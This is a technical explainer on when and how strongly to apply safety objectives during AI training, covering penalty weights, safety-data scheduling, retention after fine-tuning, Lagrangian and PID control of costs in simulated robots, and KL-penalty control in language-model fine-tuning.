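# When to Apply Safety Objectives During an AI Training Run

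## What it means to schedule a safety objective

An AI model starts as a neural network with random settings and becomes useful through a training run, a long automatic process that gradually adjusts those settings. Developers want the finished model to be both capable and safe. For example, a robot arm should not hit people, and a chatbot should not help someone build a weapon. A safety objective is anything developers add to training to make the model behave safely, such as a penalty for collisions or a collection of conversations in which an assistant declines a dangerous request. A schedule sets when the safety objective starts and how strong it is at each point of the run. Developers can apply the objective from the first step, hold it back until near the end, or increase its strength along the way.

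### How a training run proceeds

A neural network's settings are numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. To improve them, the training program needs a measure of error, called the loss. A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

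The program then computes the gradient, which tells it how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A run repeats this step many thousands of times, each time on a new batch of examples. Most developers lower the learning rate toward the end of the run, so a document used late usually changes the weights less than it would have earlier.

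Language models are trained in several stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes these stages for six open models. In pretraining, the largest model predicted the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Midtraining continued the same task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen documents, while the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak. In post-training, the team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist copies of the model, merged their weights into one model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses.

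Other developers order post-training differently. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained first with supervised fine-tuning, then with preference optimization (training on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely), and finally with reinforcement learning. "Safety training at the end" can therefore refer to quite different kinds of training at different laboratories.

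In reinforcement learning, a simulated robot, for example, observes its surroundings and acts, and the simulator returns a new situation and a reward. After several attempts, called episodes, the training program adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Language models are trained the same way, with a coding sandbox, a search engine or a simulated user in place of the robot's surroundings. In safety experiments, the simulator also returns a cost, such as one unit per collision.

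### Two ways to write a schedule

The most direct way to add a safety objective is to add a term to the loss:

L(t) = L_task + w(t) L_safety

The penalty weight w(t) depends on t, the current point in the run. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to subtract w(t) times the cost from the reward. Changing such weights between training stages is common practice. For example, Liu and colleagues also trained their model to predict one token further ahead, giving this side task a weight of 0.3 in pretraining and 0.1 in midtraining before dropping it. Some robotics methods adjust the penalty weight (a Lagrange multiplier) automatically in response to violations, so nobody has to write the schedule in advance.

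Language model developers more often schedule the data. If a share s(t) of each batch consists of safety documents, the average loss on the batch is (1 − s(t)) L_task + s(t) L_safety. Unlike raising w(t), raising s(t) also reduces the weight on the task term, because in a run of fixed length the added safety documents replace ordinary text.

Either quantity can follow one of four basic shapes. It can stay constant from the first step, jump from zero to full strength at a chosen moment (a delayed start), rise gradually (a ramp), or stay at zero until the last stage of the run, as when a developer leaves safety entirely to post-training. Real schedules combine these, and a schedule for training a robot may also change the cost limit, which is the amount of unsafe behavior permitted per episode.

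### Why early, late or gradual safety training might win

The argument for starting early is that what a model learns in pretraining tends to persist. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, objects to the assumption that pretraining yields a neutral text predictor whose values post-training can shape. It cites evidence that language models resist further training and drift back toward tendencies from pretraining, an effect known as alignment elasticity. Pretraining also uses most of the data, nearly nine-tenths of the text in the K2-Horizon example. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), by Sam, Goyal and colleagues, adds that safety training that comes too late may stay superficial, so that harmless later fine-tuning easily removes it.

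The main reason for waiting is that safety data at the very start may hold back a model that has not yet learned basic linguistic structure. Such a model probably can't learn much from an explanation of why a request is dangerous, because it can't yet follow the sentence. There is also a practical reason to wait. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* inserts alignment documents in midtraining because changes there are easier to derisk than changes to pretraining, though it acknowledges that the effects of inserting them earlier might persist better.

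Ramps appeal mostly to people who train robots. A robot that faces the full penalty before it can walk may learn to stand still because that scores best. Adding the full penalty suddenly late in the run changes which behavior scores well and may destabilize a policy that was working. Raising the penalty gradually might avoid both problems if the pace suits the learner. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) gives an example from outside safety of how much the pace can matter. It describes using reinforcement learning to train a language model to reason within a shrinking token budget, with the same starting and final budgets in every run. Fast and moderate tightening gave the best average accuracy. Slow tightening did well on easy arithmetic problems, with 86.8% accuracy on one set, but reached only 9.8% on a harder set.

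These expectations can all be right because they concern different outcomes: persistence under later training, capability, and stability during the run. An experiment that measures only one of these outcomes cannot show which schedule is best overall.

### Dose

Changing when a safety objective starts usually also changes how much safety training the model gets. Suppose a pretraining run has 600 billion tokens, and 5% of each batch is safety data once the objective starts. A model trained with the objective from the beginning gets 30 billion safety tokens, while one that starts 60% of the way through gets 12 billion, because only 240 billion tokens remain. If the first model turns out safer, the reason could be the earlier start or the 2.5 times as much safety data.

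| Schedule in a 600-billion-token run | Safety tokens at a 5% share | Share needed for 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Constant from the start | 30 billion | 5% |
| Delayed start at 20% | 24 billion | 6.25% |
| Delayed start at 60% | 12 billion | 12.5% |
| Linear ramp from zero over the whole run | 15 billion (5% at the end) | 10% at the end |
| Last tenth of the run only | 3 billion | 50% |

An experimenter can keep the total amount of safety data equal by raising its share of the training data, as in the right-hand column, but then the late safety data are much more concentrated, or the model sees the same documents repeatedly. Something other than timing always changes. Sam and colleagues, who compared several starting points in a run of this length, acknowledge that their models saw different amounts of safety data. They reply that more safety data did not consistently give safer models.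 This is some evidence that timing has an effect, but it does not measure the size of that effect.

Penalties have the same problem. A penalty weight that rises linearly from zero to w over a whole run averages half of a constant weight w, so it must end at 2w to match the total. The sum of the weights also only roughly measures the dose, since a penalty has no effect while the robot behaves safely.

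### Recency, and the difference between immediate performance and retention

A network tested immediately after training tends to show most strongly what it learned last. New training can overwrite the results of earlier training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that sees its safety data at the end of pretraining is tested soon after, while a model that saw it at the beginning has since trained on hundreds of billions of tokens about other things. This gives the late schedule an advantage in the test, but the advantage may disappear after the next stage of training.

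The size of the advantage depends on the learning rate. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports testing finished models on their training batches in the original order. Models trained at a constant learning rate had strongly overfitted the final batches. When the rate fell steadily to zero, the best-fitted batches came slightly before the end, because the last steps were too small to change the model much. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that when the rate drops in steps, the best-fitted data can come well before the end, and that high-quality data helped most when placed there.

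Wen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, show that the best time to introduce data can depend on the learning-rate schedule. They fixed the total computation and the number of high-value tokens, and changed only the point at which those tokens entered training. When the learning rate decayed throughout, mixing the high-value data in early gave a lower final loss on such data than saving it all for the end. Saving it for the end gave the lower loss when the learning rate was constant. Their data were not about safety, but the result of a safety experiment run under a single learning-rate schedule might also reverse under a different one.

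The usual remedy for recency is to train every model further on something else before testing it. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, give the definitions in a form that carries over to safety. A developer trains a model on target data D_post and obtains weights θ_post; a user then fine-tunes it on unrelated data and obtains θ_ft. Both losses use held-out examples of the target data:

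- immediate loss = L(θ_post; D_post)
- retained loss = L(θ_ft; D_post)

Feng and colleagues found that models with nearly the same immediate loss could differ clearly in retained loss. A safety score measured right after training is therefore a poor guide to how much safety remains after customers adapt the model, even through benign fine-tuning on data such as math problems.

### Path dependence

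Training is path dependent if presenting the same material in a different order produces a different model. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, uses the term more broadly, for the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. High path dependence would favor early safety work, because a property that takes hold early would tend to stay. Under low path dependence, the final stages of training determine the result, so an early check or correction may make no difference. The essay mostly takes no position on which is the case. In the comments, one reader bet that current architectures have almost no path dependence, while another argued that it probably differs between training processes, which would make it something developers can choose.

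The order of training examples can matter on its own. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic and varied only the order of the examples. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% accuracy on new problems, while random shuffling of the same examples led to 0.30%. This is an extreme result on a toy task with carefully constructed orders, and it doesn't provide an estimate of the effect in a language model.

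Comparing a network that learned task A and then B with one that learned B and then A mixes up history and recency, since the two runs end on different tasks. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) addresses this by adding a shared final phase. One network learned A, B, then C, while its twin, with identical starting weights, learned B, A, then C. Each task was a set of handwritten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, the twins reached 97% accuracy or better and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They still disagreed on about 3% of the test images, and their internal representations differed measurably. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the difference remained after 50,000 shared updates. Two models can evidently pass the same test equally well and still differ internally because of their training order, though the practical consequences were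 slight in networks this small.

Older work suggested that early training could do permanent damage. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, borrowed the idea from animal vision, where covering a young kitten's eye can permanently blind that eye. They trained networks to classify small photographs and blurred all the images for the first part of training. Every network then had 160 more passes through the sharp images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never caught up, and its error rate was up to three times the normal one. Neither confound can explain this, since all the networks saw the same number of sharp images and saw them last. Unlike blurring, turning the images upside down or permuting the labels had no lasting effect.

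Later work has both supported and qualified that finding. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found critical periods in networks simple enough to analyze with equations, and traced them to the network's depth and the structure of the data. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) reproduced the damage from blur, then nearly removed it by resetting the learning rate to its initial value when training switched to sharp images. Much of the damage that looked permanent may only have been hard to undo at a low learning rate.

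Language models seem to forget even more. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained small models on one language and then on another. The models learned the second language at least about as well as models that had alternated between the two from the start, but they lost almost all of the first. Training eight times longer on the first language did not protect it. A penalty for moving weights away from their earlier values, switched on when the language changed, did. This is a delayed start in exactly the form of the equation above. The stronger the penalty was, the worse the models learned the second language.

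A network can retain traces of training that no longer show in its behavior. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) switched speech recognition models from one language to another. In a German-to-French example, accuracy on German fell within 4,000 updates to about the level the system reached when given the wrong audio. Yet models relearned their lost language 14% faster than models that had never been trained on it learned it. The traces were mainly in the lowest layers, which process raw sound, and the higher layers kept almost nothing. Declining a dangerous request depends on what the request means, so it is more like the upside-down photographs than the blurred ones. Critical periods are therefore weak grounds for expecting early safety training to last.

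## Penalty weights that adjust themselves

A developer who fixes a penalty schedule in advance has to guess how strong a penalty the robot will need at each point in training. The most common alternative in robotics is automatic adjustment, in which the developer sets a cost limit and the penalty changes during the run according to how unsafely the robot behaves.

### A limit on expected cost

The standard mathematical form of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward and a cost for every step, and a cost limit d. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is the rule that picks the actions, here a neural network with weights θ. Its expected reward and expected cost over an episode are

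J_R(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t]

J_C(π) = E[Σ γ^t c_t]

where r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, and the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later steps count for less. The task is to maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The limit applies to an average, so with d = 25, a robot that hits nothing in half its episodes and incurs a cost of 50 in each of the others is within the limit. The definition also covers only the finished policy. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) wanted every intermediate policy to stay within the limit too, because mistakes during learning can wear out a real robot or damage its surroundings.

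### The weight as a running total

To turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one, the training program folds the limit into the objective with the Lagrange multiplier λ:

L(θ, λ) = J_R(π_θ) − λ (J_C(π_θ) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training looks for the θ that makes this expression, the Lagrangian, as large as possible and the λ that makes it as small as possible. When the cost is above the limit, a larger λ makes L smaller, so λ should rise. When the cost is below the limit, λ should fall. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), and a step of size α downhill gives the update

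λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C − d))

The maximum keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward collisions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint, which rises while the robot is over budget and can fall once it is safely under.

This is still a schedule, with λ in place of w(t), but feedback sets it. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals the starting weight plus α times the sum of all past violations, where amounts under the limit count as negative. The developer picks the limit, the starting weight and the step size α, but can't know how heavily the run will weight safety until it is over. That weighting can differ between two runs that differ only in random seed.

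When λ starts near zero, its growth often resembles a ramp. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), the weights grew during training. Early on, the controller followed power demand closely but broke its temperature limits. Later, it stayed within those limits and followed demand when they allowed it.

### Why costs oscillate and overshoot

Suppose the limit is 25, the step size is 0.01, and the weight starts at zero.

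| Update | Measured cost | Cost minus limit | Weight after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 40 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 65 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 45 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 15 | −10 | 0.9 |

The weight is at its peak of 1.0 when the robot's cost first falls to the limit of 25. The violation is then zero, so the update leaves the weight unchanged, and the next change to the policy penalizes collisions as heavily as before. Cost drops to 15, and the robot gives up reward to be safer than the limit requires. The weight starts to fall only after this drop, by a tenth. If it keeps falling until the robot takes risks again, it will be at its lowest when the cost climbs back through 25, and the cost will overshoot the limit.

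A long spell above the limit makes this worse. Ten updates at a cost of 65 would bring the weight to 4.0, and it would then take 40 updates at a cost of 15 to return to zero. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) warns that the weight can build up rapidly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is relatively unsafe. A developer can easily create these conditions by enforcing a strict limit from the first step. The paper replaces the running sum with a weighted average, in which old violations count for less over time.

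Stooke and colleagues explain the oscillation with an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988. It treats training as continuous motion. Let x be the quantities being trained, f the objective to minimize (here, the negative of the reward), and g the cost minus the limit. A dot marks a rate of change:

ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = αg

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

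ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This equation also describes a mass on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring, which pulls harder toward the limit as the violation grows, and the middle term is the friction. Platt and Barr showed that the system settles at the limit if there is enough friction in every direction, which is the case when A is positive definite. With too little friction, the system oscillates around the limit, and the penalty weight lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as in the table. Stooke and colleagues observed this lag in the training curves of a simulated four-legged robot.

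The theory offers little help with safety during training. Proofs that the method eventually reaches a good policy that stays within the limit have relied on the penalty weight changing more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that training may therefore pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

### The PID Lagrangian method

Control engineers would recognize the update as integral control, because it responds to the accumulated error. They usually combine it with two other responses in a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, one of the most widely used devices in engineering. Stooke and colleagues applied the full controller to the penalty weight:

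λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running sum of Δ (never allowed below zero), and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The three K values, called gains, set how strongly the penalty weight responds to each term.

The integral term is the old method, with K_I as the step size. It is still needed because it removes violations that would otherwise persist. The proportional term alone would fall to zero as soon as the robot reached the limit, and a robot that could still gain reward from collisions would gradually exceed the limit again.

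The proportional term responds to the current violation. With K_P and K_I both at 0.01, the five costs in the table would give weights of 0.8, 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. After the first update, the penalty is twice as strong as it would be without this term, and it is already falling when the cost reaches 25. In a real run the costs would change too, since the robot responds to the penalty. In the spring equation, a proportional term of strength β adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A, which can increase the friction but never reduce it.

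The derivative term raises the weight when the cost is rising, even if the robot is still under the limit. If the cost next rose from 15 to 23, a K_D of 0.01 would add 0.08 to the weight. The term is zero when costs fall, so it doesn't hold the robot back from becoming safer. It is sensitive to noise, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed the signal and measured the rise over 15 iterations.

They also divided the whole objective by 1 + λ. Otherwise, a large λ would make every policy update large and could destabilize learning. After the division, λ sets only the relative weights of reward and cost, which are equal at λ = 1. At λ = 4, cost gets 80 percent of the weight. They applied the same correction to the ordinary Lagrangian method, so the correction doesn't explain the differences they found.

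### The Safety Gym tests

The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced the tasks to measure progress in safe exploration and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study it. A robot moves about an open floor, earns reward for reaching goals or pressing buttons, and incurs a cost when it touches a hazard. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. The hazards move to random places each episode and often lie on the way to the goal, so speed and safety conflict. The robots range from Point, which can only turn and drive, to Doggo, which has four legs and twelve joints.

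With the ordinary Lagrangian method, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the environments. The oscillation was clear in a button-pressing task with Doggo, where cost swung up and down at each of four limits (50, 100, 150 and 200) with K_I at 0.01 and no proportional term. Setting K_P to 1 damped the swings, and reward stayed good.

A simpler fix would be to raise the step size. In a goal-reaching task with a limit of 50, this reduced the oscillations and eventually removed them, but reward fell. The team found the reason by examining the weight at each update. At a K_I of 0.1, it swung sharply between its extremes, so the robot learned almost nothing about the task during many updates. At a K_I of 0.001 with a proportional term, the weight held fairly steady and the robot could work on the task at every update.

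The team scored each run by its total violations over training. They compared K_P values of 0, 0.25 and 1 across a wide range of K_I in four environments, with four runs per setting. Proportional control reduced total violations in all four environments whenever K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. In the goal-reaching task, using both terms produced high rewards with low total violations, a result that no setting of the integral term alone could match.

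The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the button task. The team also raised the cost limit partway through some runs, from 10 to 35 for Point and from 50 to 100 for a wheeled robot. In those runs, the derivative term made cost rise more gradually toward the new limit.

A further experiment showed that the right penalty weight depends on the arbitrary scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by 10 doesn't change the best policy, but the weight must become ten times as large to have the same effect. With the gains unchanged, the weight took far longer to reach that size. Stooke and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Training then went almost identically across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

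These results are good evidence that a faster, damped response reduces harm during training. They are weaker evidence about the best time to start a safety objective, because the limit was in force from the first step in every comparison of controllers. The team also tuned the gains by hand and based all the tests on one learning algorithm.

### Low and high starting weights

The starting value of the penalty weight λ determines how much the robot can explore before the penalty restricts it. Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023), in *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Safety Gym robots with off-policy methods, which reuse experience collected by earlier versions of the policy. They set each cost limit at half the cost that a robot trained without regard to cost would accumulate. Reward rose sharply while the weight was low, dipped as the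 weight grew, and then recovered as the weight stabilized and the robot learned to do the task within the limit.

They write that a higher starting weight or step size would bring the cost to its target faster, while lower values would allow more early exploration and "potentially higher final positive rewards". They did not vary the starting weight to test this. The dip and recovery show that a robot can learn the task first and become safe afterward, but they do not show that this order produces a better policy than starting with a strong penalty.

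Another experiment in the paper gives some reason to worry about strong early penalties. Markowitz and colleagues trained robots in 24 configurations with fixed penalties and measured how much costs changed relative to rewards in the first 200,000 steps. Two popular algorithms, SAC and TD3, tended to emphasize cost more than the team's own algorithm. They matched its final score only where their early balance between cost and reward was similar. The team suggests that off-policy learners overemphasize their earliest experience, so whichever term dominates at first can crowd out the other. However, this is a correlation across configurations, and the team's algorithm performed well with the same penalties. Errors in SAC's and TD3's estimates of future reward seem to be a large part of the problem, since periodically resetting their networks helped.

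Software documentation gives similar advice but doesn't settle the question. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to a widely used library, warns that a large initial weight or step size may lead to low reward, while a small one may lead to violations. The example code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* starts the weight at 0.001 for a cost limit of 25.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested whether adjusting the weight during training is still worthwhile if the ideal weight is known in advance. On eight tasks, they trained policies with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, ten runs for each, and picked the best weight for each cost limit. They then compared it with the ordinary update and with a proportional-integral controller, at two limits per task.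 The search for fixed weights took 2,000 of their 2,480 runs, and people use automatic updates to avoid such searches.

No method was consistently best. The ordinary update's average cost at the end of training was within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases, compared with 9 each for the controller and the fixed weight. Some of the failures were tiny, but with Point in a goal-reaching task and a limit of 10, the controller ended at a cost of 27.5. The ordinary update ended at 9.1 there, with less than a third of the controller's reward. Individual runs also varied so much that Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

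This does not overturn the earlier result, because Spoor and colleagues measured only the last 5 percent of training, and the main benefit of PID control is fewer violations throughout training. They also tested only one set of gains, with K_P at 0.0001, far below the 0.25 and 1 that worked for Stooke and colleagues. Still, their result shows that the controller needs tuning and that a ranking at one cost limit may not hold at another.

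Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, changed the controller in two ways. They added a running estimate of disturbances (changes in cost that the controller's simple model doesn't predict) and subtracted their effect. They also gave the controller a target that starts at the robot's current cost and moves smoothly down to the limit. They argue that imposing the final limit at once causes abrupt jumps in the weight and cost spikes early in training.

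The table shows the percentage of training in which the robot was over its limit, for two simulated car tasks.

| Learning algorithm and task | Ordinary Lagrangian | PID | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing a box | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| PPO, racing to goals | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO, racing to goals | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG, racing to goals | 71 | 72 | 68 |

The moving target appears to matter a great deal. In a separate test with PPO on the racing task, Zhang and colleagues recorded violations 33 percent of the time with the full method and 65 percent without the moving target. When the target tightened two and a half times as fast, the rate was 63 percent. This is some of the most direct evidence in this report that applying pressure gradually can work better than applying it suddenly, though the rates varied widely between runs. The method was also sensitive to its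 gains. Changing one of them from 0.01 to 1 raised violations from 20 to 70 percent, which casts some doubt on the paper's claim to remove trial-and-error tuning.

Several other papers from 2026 address cases where the controller falls short. When a robot has several limits, each has its own weight, and the weights interact through the shared policy. *LOCU* (2026) reports that in such a task only a narrow range of PID settings, such as a K_I of 0.001, kept costs reasonably steady near their limits. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to assign a separate weight to every state, so the penalty can be high near a hazard and low elsewhere. The paper warns that the network may penalize safe places near a hazard and, as the policy changes, may stop penalizing places that are still dangerous. Its update adds a more immediate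 response to violations to keep training stable.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses the all-or-nothing tendency that Stooke and colleagues saw at large step sizes. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so for any given policy, the λ that exactly minimizes it is zero if the robot is under the limit and the maximum allowed value if it is over. The paper's replacement avoids jumps between these two values, and average cost stayed within budget in all six settings tested.

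### The same control in language models

Language model developers met a similar problem when they began using reinforcement learning on human preferences. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights to continue stories in a chosen style. People picked the best of four continuations, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and the language model then trained to score well with it. Pushed too far, such a model may produce odd text that the reward model wrongly rates highly. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

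R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the continuation, r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, ρ is the original model, and β is the penalty weight. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π's outputs are from ρ's.

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes drifted very different distances, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore fixed the distance and let β vary:

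e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

The first line computes the relative error and limits it to 20 percent in either direction, so β never changes by more than 2 percent per update. Suppose the target is 10, as it was for cheerful continuations. At a distance of 15, the relative error of 0.5 is cut to 0.2 and β rises by 2 percent. Doubling β would take 35 such updates. The two models start out identical, so the distance is zero and β falls, loosening the penalty until the model approaches the target. The penalty tightens only if the model drifts too far.

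Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller because each change in β is proportional to the error. But β accumulates those changes, as λ does in the Lagrangian update, so it can also lag behind. Because the update multiplies β rather than adding to it, β never reaches zero, and the cap prevents sudden jumps. For summarizing text, the team instead kept β constant, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

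Keeping a model close to the original is only an indirect safety objective, because it preserves whatever the original did, good or bad. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues (2023) instead limited harm itself. They had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. The language model learned to maximize reward while a Lagrange multiplier rose or fell to keep the average predicted cost under a limit. In their comparison, this balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than fixed penalty weights did. The cost is another network's prediction, not a count of collisions, so a language model can satisfy the limit and still cause harm that the cost model misses.

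## Safety limits that start loose and tighten

A robot can learn to stand still even when the penalty weight adjusts automatically, because most methods that adjust it enforce the same cost limit throughout training. Some researchers instead start with weak safety pressure and increase it as the robot gets better at its task.

Whether this makes a robot safer depends on which harm one counts. Suppose π_k is the policy after k updates, the robot runs n_k episodes with it, and training ends after K updates. With J_C again standing for the expected cost of an episode,

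harm during training = Σ n_k J_C(π_k)

harm after training = J_C(π_K) per episode

Suppose a cost limit falls in a straight line from 75 to 25 over training. A robot that always uses its full allowance will average a cost of 50 per training episode, twice as much as a robot trained under a constant limit of 25, though both end up equally safe. The extra cost hardly matters in a simulator, but it matters a great deal if the robot practices next to people.

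### Learning to stand still

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows that the range of workable penalty weights can be narrow. A simulated four-legged robot was rewarded for running around a wide circle and penalized for leaving a safe zone smaller than the circle. With a constant penalty weight of 1, it pursued the reward and incurred enormous penalties. With a weight of 5, it kept its penalties low but never learned to earn any reward.

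*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee et al., 2019) describes the same problem with ANYmal, a dog-sized, four-legged robot. Low penalties on joint force and speed produced unnatural movements that might not work on a real machine, while high penalties made the robot stand still. Standing still is a local optimum because a clumsy first attempt at a step adds more in penalties than in reward, so no small change to the policy looks like an improvement.

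Their remedy was a ramp. They multiplied the penalties by a factor k, which started at 0.3 and grew after every update:

k ← k^0.997

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power slightly below 1 makes it slightly larger. After j updates, the factor k equals 0.3^(0.997^j), which is 0.41 after 100 updates, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The factor did not apply to main goals such as matching the commanded speed, so the robot first learned to walk and then to walk within its constraints.

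The tightening depends only on the number of updates. Hwangbo and colleagues advise choosing the starting value by watching the first hundred updates for signs that the robot is standing still, and choosing the exponent so that k gets close to 1 by the end of the run. They used the same starting value and exponent for walking, running and getting up after a fall.

The policies trained in simulation for four to eleven hours and then worked on the real robot. The robot ran at 1.5 meters per second, 25 percent above its previous record, and got up from all nine positions the team placed it in. These results don't establish how much the ramp contributed, because the comparison runs removed the learned model of the robot's motors but kept the ramp. The falls during training were also all simulated, so the team had no reason to limit them.

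### Adding penalties after the task is learned

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, directly compared early and delayed penalties. They split the reward into a task part and a behavior part, which penalizes things like jerky movement and wasted effort:

r = (1 − w) r_task + w r_behavior

The control runs used the final value of w from the start. In the two-stage runs, w stayed at zero until the robot had learned the task and then rose to the same final value.

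The second stage starts when task reward plateaus. The program fits a line to recent average rewards and switches when the slope stays below 0.001, provided the reward is at least 1.5 times what the robot got with random actions. Without that second condition, the switch could happen at the beginning of training, when reward is flat because the robot hasn't learned anything yet.

In four robot-arm tasks with a final w of 0.25, the delay raised the success rate from 62.1 to 97.6 percent. For a mobile robot, it raised the average success rate over several values of w from 52.4 to 65.8 percent. But when w was 0.75, success in the arm tasks was near zero with or without the delay. A schedule can help a robot escape a local optimum, but it probably can't help if the final objective favors doing very little.

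The exact timing of the switch made little difference once the robot had enough time to learn. Switching after 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps worked about as well as the automatic trigger. Switching after 250,000 steps was worse, though still better than applying the penalties from the start. The shape of the transition mattered even less. A sudden jump in w did nearly as well as a ramp over 200,000 steps, though longer ramps showed a slight tendency to do better.

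That is evidence that abruptly adding penalties doesn't ruin a working policy, but only in a mild case. The penalties concerned smoothness and effort, and the task reward remained part of the objective after the switch. Freitag and colleagues also averaged performance over the last 50,000 steps, which would miss a temporary collapse just after an abrupt switch. Their learning algorithms could reuse old experience by rescoring it with the new w, and deleting that experience at the switch made training less stable. The results also cover only finished policies. A robot that isn't penalized for jerky movement in the first stage presumably moves more jerkily during that stage, which would matter on real hardware.

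Results elsewhere are mixed. Freitag and colleagues cite work on assembly robots in which Leyendecker and colleagues got a working policy by raising constraint weights as task success improved. They also cite a study of automated trucks in which Pathare and colleagues added reward terms in three stages and found little benefit.

Other recent projects have changed the ramp or applied it to another part of training. In *Reward Training Wheels* (2025), a separate teacher program adapts the auxiliary rewards to the robot's progress, so nobody has to set their schedule in advance. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a curriculum from the tasks instead. Trained this way, a later model of ANYmal reached 2.5 meters per second on terrain that included stairs, slopes and gravel.

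### The case for a strict limit throughout

Like Stooke and colleagues, Achiam and colleagues want training itself to be safe, since a factory robot learning by trial and error could injure someone nearby. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), therefore tries to keep every policy in the run within the cost limit.

CPO doesn't carry a penalty weight over from one update to the next. At each update, it looks for the new policy π′ with the highest predicted reward that meets two conditions:

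J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

D_KL(π′, π) ≤ δ

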